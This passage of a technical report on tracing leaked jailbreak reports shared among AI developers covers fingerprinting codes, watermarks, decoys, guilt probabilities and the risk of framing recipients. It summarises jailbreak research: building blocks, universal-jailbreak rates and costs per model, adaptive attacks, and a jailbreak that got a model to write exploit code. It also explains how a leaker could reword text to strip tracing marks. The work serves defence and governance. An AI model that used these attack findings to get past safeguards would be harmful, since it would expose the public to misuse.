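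The premises are realistic for marks in the wording of a short technical report. The leaker probably understands the report well enough to judge a rewrite, and can run a changed prompt on a model to see whether it still works. A language model can supply the rewording. Moving from one acceptable phrasing to another is easy in explanatory prose. It is harder in code and exact prompts, but those contain few marks to remove.

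The technical condition may not hold for marks based on facts, because a leaker who has seen only one fact from a pair can produce texts containing the other only by guessing. This makes it difficult to forge another recipient's codeword, but the leaker can still delete the fact. Whether deletion lowers the report's quality depends on who is judging. An engineer may want every test result, while a leaker may be satisfied with a paragraph that explains the trick.

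The theorem doesn't rule out tracing a lightly edited report, but it suggests that a patient leaker can remove any mark that depends on wording. The facts most likely to survive are those the leaker can't omit without making the leak less useful.

### What the marks cost the engineers

Those are also the facts that every recipient needs. If only some copies mention that an attack fails in long conversations, developers with the other copies may waste days discovering this, or build a defence that overlooks it. If the distributor varies only unimportant facts between copies, engineers lose little, but a leaker who summarises the report will probably drop most of the marks.

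False details would be worse. Suppose the true success rate of an attack is 65%, but one copy says 62% and another says 68%. A developer that measured 65% on its own model might conclude that its model was slightly more or less vulnerable than the one in the report, when there was no difference. Rounding is safer because "65%" and "about two-thirds" are both accurate. However, a paraphrase could easily turn one into the other.

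Sampling might be a better compromise. If the distributor ran a jailbreak 200 times, it could give every recipient the overall results and the working prompts, but a different set of ten sample answers. No copy would contain anything false, and engineers would lose little because the samples all illustrate the same behaviour. The marks would survive only if the leaker quoted or described particular examples.

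Even harmless differences between copies can confuse recipients who work together on a fix. Engineers from two companies might notice that their reports describe different tests, and waste time working out whether they are dealing with the same jailbreak. They would also learn where some of the marks are. The distributor could avoid the confusion by telling recipients that copies differ in minor details, and by giving each jailbreak a reference number that is the same in every copy.

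## When only the working attack escapes

Sometimes a jailbreak leaks without any of the report's text. A prompt turns up on a forum, or a developer notices that strangers are using the technique. Marks in the explanatory text don't help then, and marks in the prompt last only until somebody rewrites the attack. The distributor can still check who had received the jailbreaks that leaked. But this evidence is weak unless recipients got different jailbreaks, and deliberately sending different ones means hiding real flaws from developers who need to fix them. An outsider might also have found the jailbreak independently. In July 2026, testers could find a new one for under $300 on two of four leading models.

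### The idea and the wording

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 67 building blocks of jailbreaks. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the rest strengthen, disguise or follow up on it. A complete attack combines several blocks, and an attacker can word each one in countless ways.

Suppose the distributor sends six recipients the same prompt with small differences in phrasing. If D's version appears on a forum unchanged, the phrasing points to D. But if somebody understands the trick and writes a new prompt, it may not contain a single phrase from D's copy. The new prompt only has to work, while a reworded report has to keep some of the facts.

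People who use a leaked prompt have a reason to rewrite it even if they have never heard of marks. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely. Honest recipients will rewrite the prompt too. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template for later tests, and a leaked template might contain only the recipient's own wording.

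### A different working example for each recipient

A distributor could make the mark harder to remove by giving each recipient a different working example of the same jailbreak. One company's prompt might mention a library and another's a hotel, or the prompts might combine different building blocks. The difference would reveal whose example leaked only if four conditions held:

- every version works about equally well on every recipient's models
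- the attack fails if somebody removes or replaces the distinctive part
- outsiders are unlikely to choose the same part by themselves
- the distributor gets to see the prompt that attackers use

The first two conditions conflict. If the attack works with the library, the hotel and four other settings, none of them is essential. A leaker doesn't know which settings the other recipients got, but can try replacements until one works.

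On a weakly defended model, that might not take long. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 attacks at random and found that 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, meaning that each worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. None was universal against Claude Fable 5, so a leaker would probably struggle to replace an essential part of an attack on that model. But the distributor would have just as much trouble finding six versions to send.

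Even if every version works, some may work better than others. In these tests, some building blocks helped across models and fields, while the effect of others varied. A developer might therefore receive an example that happens to fail on its own model.

The last condition depends on where the attack happens. Only the company that runs a model sees the prompts people send to it. If attackers use the jailbreak on C's model, the evidence is in C's logs, and C may be one of the suspects. If they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer sees the prompt.

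### Why cryptographic tracing doesn't work for prompts

Cryptographers can mark a program's behavior rather than the way its code is written. The best-studied case is the pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. Encryption and login systems rely on such functions.

Goyal, Kim and colleagues introduced a traceable version in *Beyond Software Watermarking*. Each user gets a differently marked key, and all the keys compute almost exactly the same function. If a user builds a program from their key and passes it on, an investigator can run the program on test inputs to work out whose key it contains. Earlier schemes could trace only programs that closely reproduced the function's outputs. A program that produced just the first quarter of each output would escape, although the paper shows that this is enough to recover a recognisable version of an encrypted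 picture. The new scheme's guarantee covers any program that can tell the function's outputs from random ones on randomly chosen inputs.

The tracing method resembles Boneh and Shaw's staircase code. Suppose six recipients hold keys numbered 1 to 6. The investigator prepares test inputs at hidden levels from 0 to 7, and each key works only up to its own level. A program built from key 4 works at level 4 and fails at level 5. Only the holder of key 4 can tell those two levels apart, so a drop in performance between them shows that somebody used key 4.

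In the version of this scheme that relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, two colluders can recover the master key. Maitra and Wu, in *Traceable PRFs*, fixed this with a fingerprinting code. They use a separate function for each mark, and a recipient's codeword determines whether they get the 0 or 1 version of that function's key. They then combine the outputs so that a program works only if it can handle every function. Colluders who all have version 0 of a key can't produce version 1, and they can't leave that function out. The cryptography therefore enforces the marking assumption, which we can only hope holds for text. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) still uses the same two components, a fingerprinting code and a function that can carry a single 0 or 1.

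None of this protection applies to a prompt. An attacker can delete part of a prompt and test whether the rest still works, whereas Maitra and Wu's construction makes every part necessary. People can also discover a jailbreak by experimenting with the model, whereas nobody can reconstruct a pseudorandom function without a key.

The guarantee also has an exception that matters for jailbreaks. Goyal and colleagues note that nobody could trace a program that stores just one input and its output, because it contains no other information about the key. Their definition excludes such programs because these are useless to an attacker. A leaked prompt is similarly small, but if it is a universal jailbreak, that one prompt is useful to an attacker.

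### Working out who held the leaked items

The combination of leaked prompts might identify the leaker even if the individual prompts don't. Frontier Model Forum members exchange whole repositories of jailbreaks, and recipients may hold different parts of a collection. In 2011 Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina published a model for this situation that estimates how likely each recipient is to have leaked at least one item.

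The model needs two numbers for each leaked item. One is *p*, the probability that the item came from somewhere other than a recipient. The other is *k*, the number of recipients who held it. If the item did come from a recipient, the model treats all the holders as equally likely sources, so each has a (1 − *p*)/*k* chance of having leaked it. A recipient's guilt probability combines these chances across all the leaked items the recipient held:

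guilt = 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)/*k*₁] × [1 − (1 − *p*)/*k*₂] × …

Suppose three jailbreaks leak, and each had a 20% chance of coming from elsewhere. A held all three and shared each with one other recipient:

| Recipient | Leaked items held | Calculation | Guilt probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 − 0.6³ | 78% |
| B | 1 | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
| C | 2 | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
| D | 3 | 1 − 0.6 | 40% |
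| E, F | None | – | 0% |

The probabilities add up to more than 100% because several recipients may have leaked. The model assumes each item leaked independently, which is often unrealistic. If exactly one of the four holders leaked everything it had, B could be the source only if items 2 and 3 both came from elsewhere, which has a 4% chance. If the four were equally suspect at the start, A's probability would rise to 89% and the others' probabilities would each fall below 4%.

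The independence assumption can also produce absurd results. If six recipients all hold the same 20 jailbreaks and all 20 leak, the formula gives every recipient a guilt probability of 94%, because it treats each leak as if the culprit were chosen anew. A distributor should therefore pay more attention to the differences between recipients' scores than to the percentages themselves. The formula also doesn't count items that didn't leak. A company that received 500 jailbreaks, including the three that leaked, would get the same score as one that received only those three, although the second company's whole collection is now public.

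Even 89% is far too low to support an accusation under the 0.1% false accusation rate used for the codes. The distributor could do better by sending each jailbreak to a random half of the recipients. If one recipient leaked 13 of them, the chance that any of the five innocent recipients also held all 13 would be about 0.06%. The calculation is the same as for 13 marks in a document, but here each mark is a real flaw that about three developers don't know about.

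A distributor can make the collections differ without withholding much that recipients need. A jailbreak that affects only A's and B's models doesn't need to go to anyone else, so some differences will arise naturally. A repository may also contain many prompts that use almost the same trick. Timm and colleagues measure the similarity of two attacks by dividing the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either. If one attack has four blocks and another has five, and they share three, the similarity is 3/6, or 50%. A distributor could use this measure to find near-duplicates, then send every recipient all the techniques but a different selection of prompts. This would help trace somebody who dumped part of the repository online, but not somebody who learned a technique and wrote a new prompt.

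### Decoys and the cost of withholding a flaw

A decoy is a fake item that only one recipient gets. Nobody else could have supplied it, so *p* is close to zero, *k* is 1, and the formula gives a guilt probability near 100%. The fake names in Alberta's voter list worked this way.

Jailbreaks are much harder to fake convincingly because anyone can test them. A leaker who tested a decoy and saw it fail would probably leave it out. Engineers at the honest recipients might also train a defence against an attack that doesn't exist. A decoy that did work would expose a real flaw that the distributor had hidden from the other developers.

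A harmless jailbreak might be a reasonable compromise. The distributor could give each recipient a different prompt that gets past some trivial restriction. Withholding that prompt from the other recipients would do little damage. A leaker looking for one dangerous technique would ignore it, but someone who stole or published the whole repository might not notice it among hundreds of other jailbreaks.

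Decoys can also raise an alarm when somebody uses them. Schneier on Security's *Fake Documents that Alarm if Opened* (2011) describes US Defense Department software that generated realistic fake documents, which sent a signal when opened. The post calls the approach decent but warns of many practical problems. A decoy prompt doesn't need special software, because it does nothing until somebody sends it to a model. If the distributor is a developer, it can watch for the prompt on its own systems, but it would have to exclude the recipient's legitimate tests and would miss attacks on other companies' models.

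Withholding a serious jailbreak from a developer to improve tracing is very hard to justify. It would undermine the simultaneous notice that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for all affected developers. An attacker who gets a refusal from one model can try another, so leaving one developer uninformed could undo much of the benefit of the others' fixes. It would also harm that developer's users immediately, while the tracing evidence helps only if the report leaks.

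### Whether somebody found it independently

All these calculations depend on *p*, the chance that a jailbreak came from elsewhere. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggested estimating it with an experiment in which someone with skills and resources similar to an outsider's tries to find the items. FAR.AI's tests are close to such an experiment for jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
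|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a stranger would spend. But according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the successful attacks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about 15 minutes.

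Despite the zeros, someone could still find a jailbreak for the two stronger models, because Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not methods that adjust the prompt in response to the model's answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that both models resisted most attacks, but that these adaptive methods accounted for most of the successes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that somebody has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

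An investigator needs to know how easily somebody else could find the same universal jailbreak, but the figures only show how easily somebody can find any universal jailbreak. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If all were equally likely, a search of 1,000 combinations would have a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of including a particular one. But each of FAR.AI's searches covered all 23 blocks that carry the harmful request. Two people who search this way are therefore almost certain to try the same central idea, but very unlikely to try the same full combination.

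An investigator should check how much of the attack in a confidential report matches the public prompt. A match in only the central idea is weak evidence of a leak, particularly if the model is poorly defended. A match in every building block is much stronger evidence, but experts tend to favour the same few effective blocks, so two experts are more likely to arrive at the same combination independently than two random searches would be. If all the recipients got the same prompt, even a perfect match doesn't help identify which one leaked it.

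A higher *p* quickly weakens the case against any one recipient. If *p* were 80% instead of 20%, A's guilt probability in the earlier example would fall from 78% to 27%, and B's from 40% to 10%. A longer embargo has a similar effect. If an outsider has a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak each month, the chance over a three-month embargo is 49%, and A's guilt probability would be 59%.

As safeguards improve and jailbreaks become harder to find, independent discovery becomes a less plausible explanation for a match. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

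Sometimes investigators see only the results of an attack, which can be even more misleading. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's tests of the findings in Amazon's June report. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

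Finding that exploit in a real attack would have been poor evidence that the attacker had Amazon's technique, or had even used Fable 5. But Anthropic's tests compared what the models could produce and didn't measure how hard it was to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so they don't show that the technique was easy to rediscover. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor.

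The developer of the attacked model has better evidence because it can see the prompts. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. A sudden rise in blocked requests might show that the technique was spreading and roughly when this began. But the classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so someone would have to read a sample of the prompts before concluding there had been a leak.

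### Traces left by training

A jailbreak can also leak through training data. Forum members may use shared reports to make synthetic training examples, and a contractor or another company might obtain those examples. The distributor might then see only a model trained on them.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that a model trained on enough watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the watermark's preference for certain words. They call this effect radioactivity, and an investigator with the watermark's key can test for it in the model's output. Without a watermark, it is difficult in realistic conditions to show that a model trained on a particular text.

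*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a test could detect the trace when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 that a model not trained on that text would give such a result. If each of six recipients had a different key, testing all six would raise the chance of a false match to at most 6 in 100,000, still well under 0.1%. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a similar method that needs only the suspect model's answers and can use different keys to tell datasets apart.

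It is less clear how long the trace lasts. In the *Leave No TRACE* tests, it survived further training on a large amount of unmarked text. But *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. These results may be compatible, since a trace too faint to count as a working watermark could still show up in a sensitive statistical test.

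A single jailbreak report is probably too short for this to work. A 2,000-word report would make up 5% of a training set only if the whole set had 40,000 words, which is tiny. A large repository would work better. The recipient would also have to train on the watermarked text itself. If it used another model to write new examples of the same jailbreak, the new wording would remove most of the watermark.

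The suspect material may also be mixed with public data, duplicates and synthetic samples, and developers may fine-tune the model again later. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of ways to protect images, points out both problems, and they apply to text too.

Classifiers, which are among the systems developers are most likely to train on jailbreaks, present a further problem because they may answer only "block" or "allow", leaving no wording to examine. *Leave No TRACE* acknowledges that short or predictable outputs weaken its test. A distributor could instead put a different odd but harmless phrase in each recipient's examples and check whether the suspect classifier reacts to one of the phrases. This would resemble the secret questions Nasery and colleagues used to fingerprint language models, but nobody appears to have tested it on jailbreak classifiers.

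A trace in a model would be suspicious only if the model's developer had never received the report, since the Forum's terms allow recipients to train on what they receive. Even then, the key would show whose copy had reached that developer, but not who had passed it on.

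## From a matching mark to a named company

A strong match shows whose copy of a report leaked, but not who leaked it. An employee might have passed it on, a contractor might have been careless, or an intruder might have stolen it. The distributor could also have forged the match, because it knows every recipient's codeword. A match is therefore a good reason to question a company privately, but not enough to accuse it in public.

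### What a match proves

In December 2015, Quentin Tarantino's film The Hateful Eight appeared online before its release. The FBI traced the leak to Andrew Kosove, co-chief executive of Alcon Entertainment, according to Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015). The disc's watermark showed it was his copy, but an office assistant had signed for it. Kosove said the disc "never touched my hands" and that he hadn't known it had arrived, according to Global News' *Leaked ‘Hateful Eight’ screener traced to ‘Point Break’ producer*.

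A watermark can also point to the wrong organisation. In August 2017, an episode of Game of Thrones appeared online three days before its broadcast, carrying the watermark of Star India, the local distributor. But the leak came from Prime Focus Technologies, a contractor that processed the series for an Indian streaming site. The contractor blamed its own current and former employees, according to Post Magazine's *Prime Focus Technologies responds to Game of Thrones leak* (2017). Reuters' *4 Arrested in India After ‘Game of Thrones’ Leak* (2017) reported that police arrested three employees and one former employee.

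A jailbreak report could leak in the same way if a recipient gave its copy to an outside evaluator. *Lime* (Backes, Grimm and Kate, 2014) proposes that every organisation that passes on a document add a mark identifying the next holder. After a leak, an auditor starts with the owner and follows the marks to the last organisation in the chain. This could have distinguished a leak by Star India from one by its contractor, but each extra mark takes up space, and the marks still don't identify the person responsible within an organisation.

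Even a perfect mark would leave doubt about who leaked the report. Pfitzmann and Waidner, in *Anonymous Fingerprinting*, describe a system that gives the seller cryptographic proof of whose copy leaked. They note that a court would still have to consider whether someone stole the copy from an honest buyer.

### From a match to a probability

How strongly a match should make an investigator suspect a company depends on how likely the company's copy was to be the source before the match was found, and on how many times more likely the match is if that copy was the source than if it wasn't. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds that the copy was the source.

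Suppose there is a 30% chance that a leak came from one of six recipients' copies and a 70% chance that it came from the distributor's own staff or drafts. If the six copies are equally likely, each has a 5% chance of being the source, or odds of 1 to 19. Then an excerpt turns up that matches D's copy at all ten of its marks. If D's copy wasn't the source, the chance of a full match is 1 in 1,024. If it was, the chance is about 78%, assuming that whoever copied the text got one mark in 40 wrong. The match is therefore about 800 times likelier if D's copy is the source. The odds become 800 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

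Rewording weakens the evidence. If it flips a quarter of the marks, each match multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and each mismatch halves them. Nine matches and two mismatches then multiply the odds by about 10, which gives a probability of about 34% that D leaked the report. D might be the strongest suspect among the six, but the leak would more likely have come from somewhere else.

The table shows how much the starting point matters. The last column is for a leaker who copies all 13 marks of the simplest scheme unchanged.

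| Chance before the match | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 800 | Ratio of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 89% | 99% |
| 5% | 34% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 6 | 67% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

These are probabilities that the copy leaked, not that the company leaked it. Suppose that when a recipient's copy leaks, outsiders stole it one time in four. If the match makes it 98% likely that D's copy leaked, the chance that somebody with authorised access released it is only about 73%. The marks also can't show whether D's managers knew.

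### False accusations over many leaks

Even when the false accusation rate is 0.1%, a much larger share of accusations can be wrong, because that share also depends on how many leakers the distributor catches. Suppose a distributor investigates 1,000 leaks, of which 100 came from recipients. At that rate, it will accuse an innocent recipient about once. If the leakers copied the text unchanged, it will catch nearly all 100, and about 1% of its accusations will be wrong. If they reworded the text so heavily that it catches only four, about 20% will be wrong.

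The risk also grows with the number of leaks. At a 0.1% rate per leak, the chance of at least one wrong accusation in 100 leaks is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or almost 10%. To keep the total risk at 0.1%, the distributor could allow only 0.001% per leak. The simplest scheme would then need 20 marks instead of 13, and a collusion-resistant code would be about 50% longer.

Every test adds to the risk of a false accusation, whether or not there was a leak, so the risk can be high even if six developers never have 100 leaks. If the distributor automatically checked 1,000 suspicious forum posts at the 0.1% rate, it would have a 63% chance of wrongly accusing somebody at least once. Trying several ways of reading the marks in the same post would increase the risk.

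One safeguard is to check first whether the text came from the report, using a mark that is the same in every copy. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes a similar combination for AI-generated text, with one signal to show that a text is marked and another to identify the user. It also proves that some watermarks cannot avoid false positives. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against relying on a watermark alone as evidence in high-stakes cases.

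### How a distributor could frame a recipient

The distributor has every copy, so it could publish D's copy and blame D. It might do this to hide a leak by its own staff or to harm a rival, since any member of the Frontier Model Forum could distribute a report. An intruder who stole the distributor's records could also frame D. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that a seller in this position can't prove anything to a third party, because it could have made up everything in the leaked copy.

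This uncertainty also helps guilty recipients. Backes and colleagues note that if a sender can frame a recipient, any recipient who leaks can claim to have been framed.

With Tardos's code, the distributor might not need to forge a copy, because only it knows the secret biases used to score the marks. Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues (2010), in *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes*, showed that a dishonest distributor could wait for a leak and then replace some of the biases until an innocent recipient's score crossed the threshold. In their simulation of a code with 1,000 marks and three colluders, changing 20–30% of the biases pushed innocent recipients' scores above the colluders' original scores. The false biases follow the same distribution as the real ones, so a judge who examined them would see nothing unusual.

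### Protecting recipients from framing

In Boneh and Shaw's frameproof codes, a coalition up to a chosen size can't produce the codeword of anyone outside it. A simple version for six recipients uses six marks, with 100000 as A's codeword, 010000 as B's, and so on. If A isn't in the coalition, all the colluders have version 0 of the first mark, so under the marking assumption they can't produce A's codeword. With this code, D and E couldn't have framed B as they did with the museum notice, but they could have published 000000, which wouldn't have identified them either. No frameproof code stops a distributor that knows all the codewords from framing a recipient.

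Asymmetric fingerprinting, which cryptographers introduced in 1996, addresses that problem. The recipient gets a marked copy that the distributor doesn't see. If that copy leaks, the distributor can use its marks to prove to others who received it. Versions designed for selling films, music and other files are called buyer-seller protocols.

The Lime system applies the same principle to confidential documents:

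1. The distributor splits the document into parts and makes two versions of each part.
2. It encrypts each version with a different key.
3. The recipient chooses a version of each part at random and gets only that version's key. A technique called oblivious transfer hides the choice from the distributor.
4. The recipient also gets a signed statement for each part, which it can use later to prove its choice.
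5. After a leak, an independent auditor compares the marks with the recipient's choices.

To forge the recipient's copy, the distributor would have to guess every choice, and with 20 parts its chance of success would be about one in a million. Backes and colleagues tested Lime on images and recovered all the marks correctly. But their proof assumes that nobody can remove a mark without ruining the document. They acknowledge that no available watermark is that strong, and marks in a report's wording can certainly be removed without ruining the report.

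Three colluders can defeat Lime because its choices are like fair coin tosses. An earlier scheme by Charpentier and colleagues avoids this weakness by using Tardos's code. For a mark with a bias of 0.21, it's as if the distributor laid out 100 face-down cards, 21 of them carrying version 1, and the recipient picked one without showing it. The distributor has already published the cards in encrypted form, in a record that nobody can alter, so it can't change the biases after a leak.

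The distributor later learns roughly half of each recipient's codeword so that it can draw up a list of suspects. A judge then checks the suspects against the full codewords. The half that the distributor doesn't know must be long enough to support a reliable decision by itself, so Charpentier and colleagues estimate that the code must be twice as long. For three colluders, that would mean about 600 marks, more than even the optimistic estimate of what a 2,000-word report can hold.

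Both systems would also make editing harder, because the distributor never sees the finished copies and would have to make sure in advance that every combination of wordings reads naturally.

A simpler precaution is for the distributor to give the codewords and biases to a neutral party before sending out the report. Or it could publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short string that would no longer match if anyone changed the records. Either method would keep the distributor from changing its records after a leak without being caught, but the distributor would still know the codewords and could forge a recipient's copy.

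The neutral party could also prevent forgery by choosing the codewords and sending out the copies itself. A clearinghouse would be a natural choice because it doesn't compete with the recipients. But the recipients would have to trust its staff and security, since anyone who stole its records could forge any copy. Two organisations could reduce this risk by each choosing half the marks, so that neither could forge a complete match alone.

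A similar precaution exists for AI-generated text. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system with two watermarks and two keys, so an investigator can still identify the source if the first key leaks. The system's resistance to tampering still needs to be tested.

None of these precautions helps if somebody steals D's copy and publishes it. The marks will correctly identify the copy as D's, and D will have to show that it was stolen.

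### False text with genuine marks

A leaker can also mislead people without forging any marks. Suppose D's copy of a report states that a jailbreak fails on a rival's model. The leaker changes "fails" to "works" and posts the page. The marks elsewhere on the page still match D's copy, so they seem to confirm that the page is genuine.

This is called piggyback spoofing, and it is hardest to prevent when the watermark survives editing well. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with it by putting two watermarks in the same text. The robust one depends on each token and the token before it, so changing a word damages only a small part of the watermark. The fragile one depends on all the text up to that point, so changing one word breaks it from there to the end. If the robust watermark is present but the fragile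 one is broken, somebody has altered the text.

In tests with two language models, the researchers replaced random words or reversed the sentiment of a passage. Their system detected 89.5–100% of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 1% of the intact ones. No single watermark they tested detected more than 23.1%. The paired watermarks are less useful for detecting changes near the end of a text, because little of the fragile watermark comes after those changes. The system identifies the model that wrote the text, so tracing a recipient would require a different key or codeword for each copy.

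A distributor of jailbreak reports can detect changes more easily by comparing the leaked page with the original. A fragile watermark would be more useful if an outside auditor had to check the page without seeing the confidential report.

### Benefits and costs for a group of rivals

Marks might prevent some leaks. Backes and colleagues did not test this, but they expect people to leak less if they know that others can hold them accountable. Marks would probably deter careless employees most, since a determined leaker can reword the text.

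Marks can also shorten an investigation. In Alberta, fake names in the voter list led investigators to one party's copy. If a leaked jailbreak report strongly matched D's copy, the distributor would have a reason to question D first and could spare the other five companies an intrusive inquiry. Without such a match, a whole group may come under suspicion, as happened when Microsoft restricted its Chinese partners after the SharePoint attacks. But a match with D doesn't fully clear the others, because one of them may have colluded with D or stolen its copy.

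The main drawback of tracing leaks is that it damages trust, and the Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as "heavily trust-dependent". A company that knows a report could become evidence against it might have lawyers review the report before its engineers see it. It might also limit access to a few employees, which would make leaks less likely but could delay a fix. Because the Forum's agreement is voluntary, a company that felt unfairly accused could stop sharing the jailbreaks it finds.

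Public accusations carry legal risks too. Coleen Rooney, a British media personality, suspected somebody was passing stories from her private Instagram account to the press. She invented stories and showed them to only one follower, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vardy 0 – 1 Rooney* (2022). When these also leaked, she announced on Twitter that the source was "Rebekah Vardy's account", and Vardy sued for libel.

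Rooney's post named Vardy's "account", but a judge ruled that it meant Vardy herself had regularly and secretly given The Sun information from Rooney's private posts, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Vardy v Rooney 2022 EWHC 2017 QB Press Summary* (2022). Rooney therefore had to prove more than her trap had shown. She won because the trial judge found that Vardy was party to the leaks, although Vardy's agent had probably carried them out. The judge rejected Rooney's other defence, that publishing the accusation was in the public interest, the legal blog Inforrm (2022) reported.

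A distributor that announced "D's copy leaked" might have the same problem, at least in England. Readers could take the statement to mean that D leaked the report, and the marks alone wouldn't prove that. A failed accusation would also hurt the accuser. Pfitzmann and Waidner wanted their system to protect honest sellers from making wrong accusations, because losing a trial would usually damage the seller's reputation.

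A written finding that a member had leaked a dangerous jailbreak might also trigger a legal duty to report the incident to regulators, depending on the law. The Forum advises against designing a sharing system that triggers such a duty by accident. It could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who would receive a finding and what they would have to do with it.

### Access logs and view-only copies

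Marks are not the only way to investigate or prevent a leak:

| Method | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Show whose copy leaked | Rewording can remove them |
| Access logs | Show who opened or downloaded the file | They don't cover copies made outside the system |
| View-only access | Makes copying harder | Engineers can't easily test the prompts |

Access logs can identify individuals. Prime Focus used its system logs in the investigation that led to the arrests over the Game of Thrones leak. Combining logs with marks can narrow the list of suspects. If 40 engineers at six companies opened a report, the logs alone leave 40 suspects, but if the marks point to company D and seven of those engineers work there, only seven remain.

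The distributor can keep its own logs if engineers read the report on the distributor's server. Once a company downloads the report, only that company's logs show who used it, so the distributor has to rely on records that a suspect controls. Logs also don't show whether an engineer who read the report later described the jailbreak to a friend.

View-only access could prevent casual forwarding, but people can still photograph a screen or take notes. During negotiations over a US-EU trade agreement, elected representatives could read the documents only under guard in a secure room, according to Common Dreams (2016). Greenpeace Netherlands still obtained and published a large part of the text, though the leak may not have come from someone who used the reading room.

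Greenpeace also retyped the document and removed modifications because it might have contained changes meant to identify the source, according to *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws*. Any differences in wording would have survived the retyping unless Greenpeace recognised them.

View-only access would also make a shared jailbreak report much less useful, because recipients need to run the prompts on their own models. A distributor could keep the explanation on its own server and let engineers download only the prompts, but the prompts are the most dangerous part of the report and have the least room for marks.

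### Whether to tell recipients about the marks

Keeping the marks secret might help catch a careless leaker who would otherwise have reworded the text. But an engineer who asked an AI model to summarise a report might discover the marks by accident. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested whether six language models could detect ten ways of hiding marks in characters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the marked text from the original every time. No model could extract the hidden message, though newer models may be better at this.

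Marking the reports secretly could look like spying, particularly if the distributor was a competitor. It also can't deter leaks, and it would give recipients no chance to object to the accusation rule or ask for protection against framing.

Telling recipients that their copies are marked doesn't break the codes, as long as the codewords and biases stay secret. The distributor should still keep the positions of the marks secret, because a leaker who knew them could change only the marked phrases.

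*Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* recommends clear disclosure. A group like the Forum could sensibly include this in its sharing agreement. The agreement could specify how strong a match must be, who checks it, and how long a company has to examine its logs and respond before anyone else learns its name.
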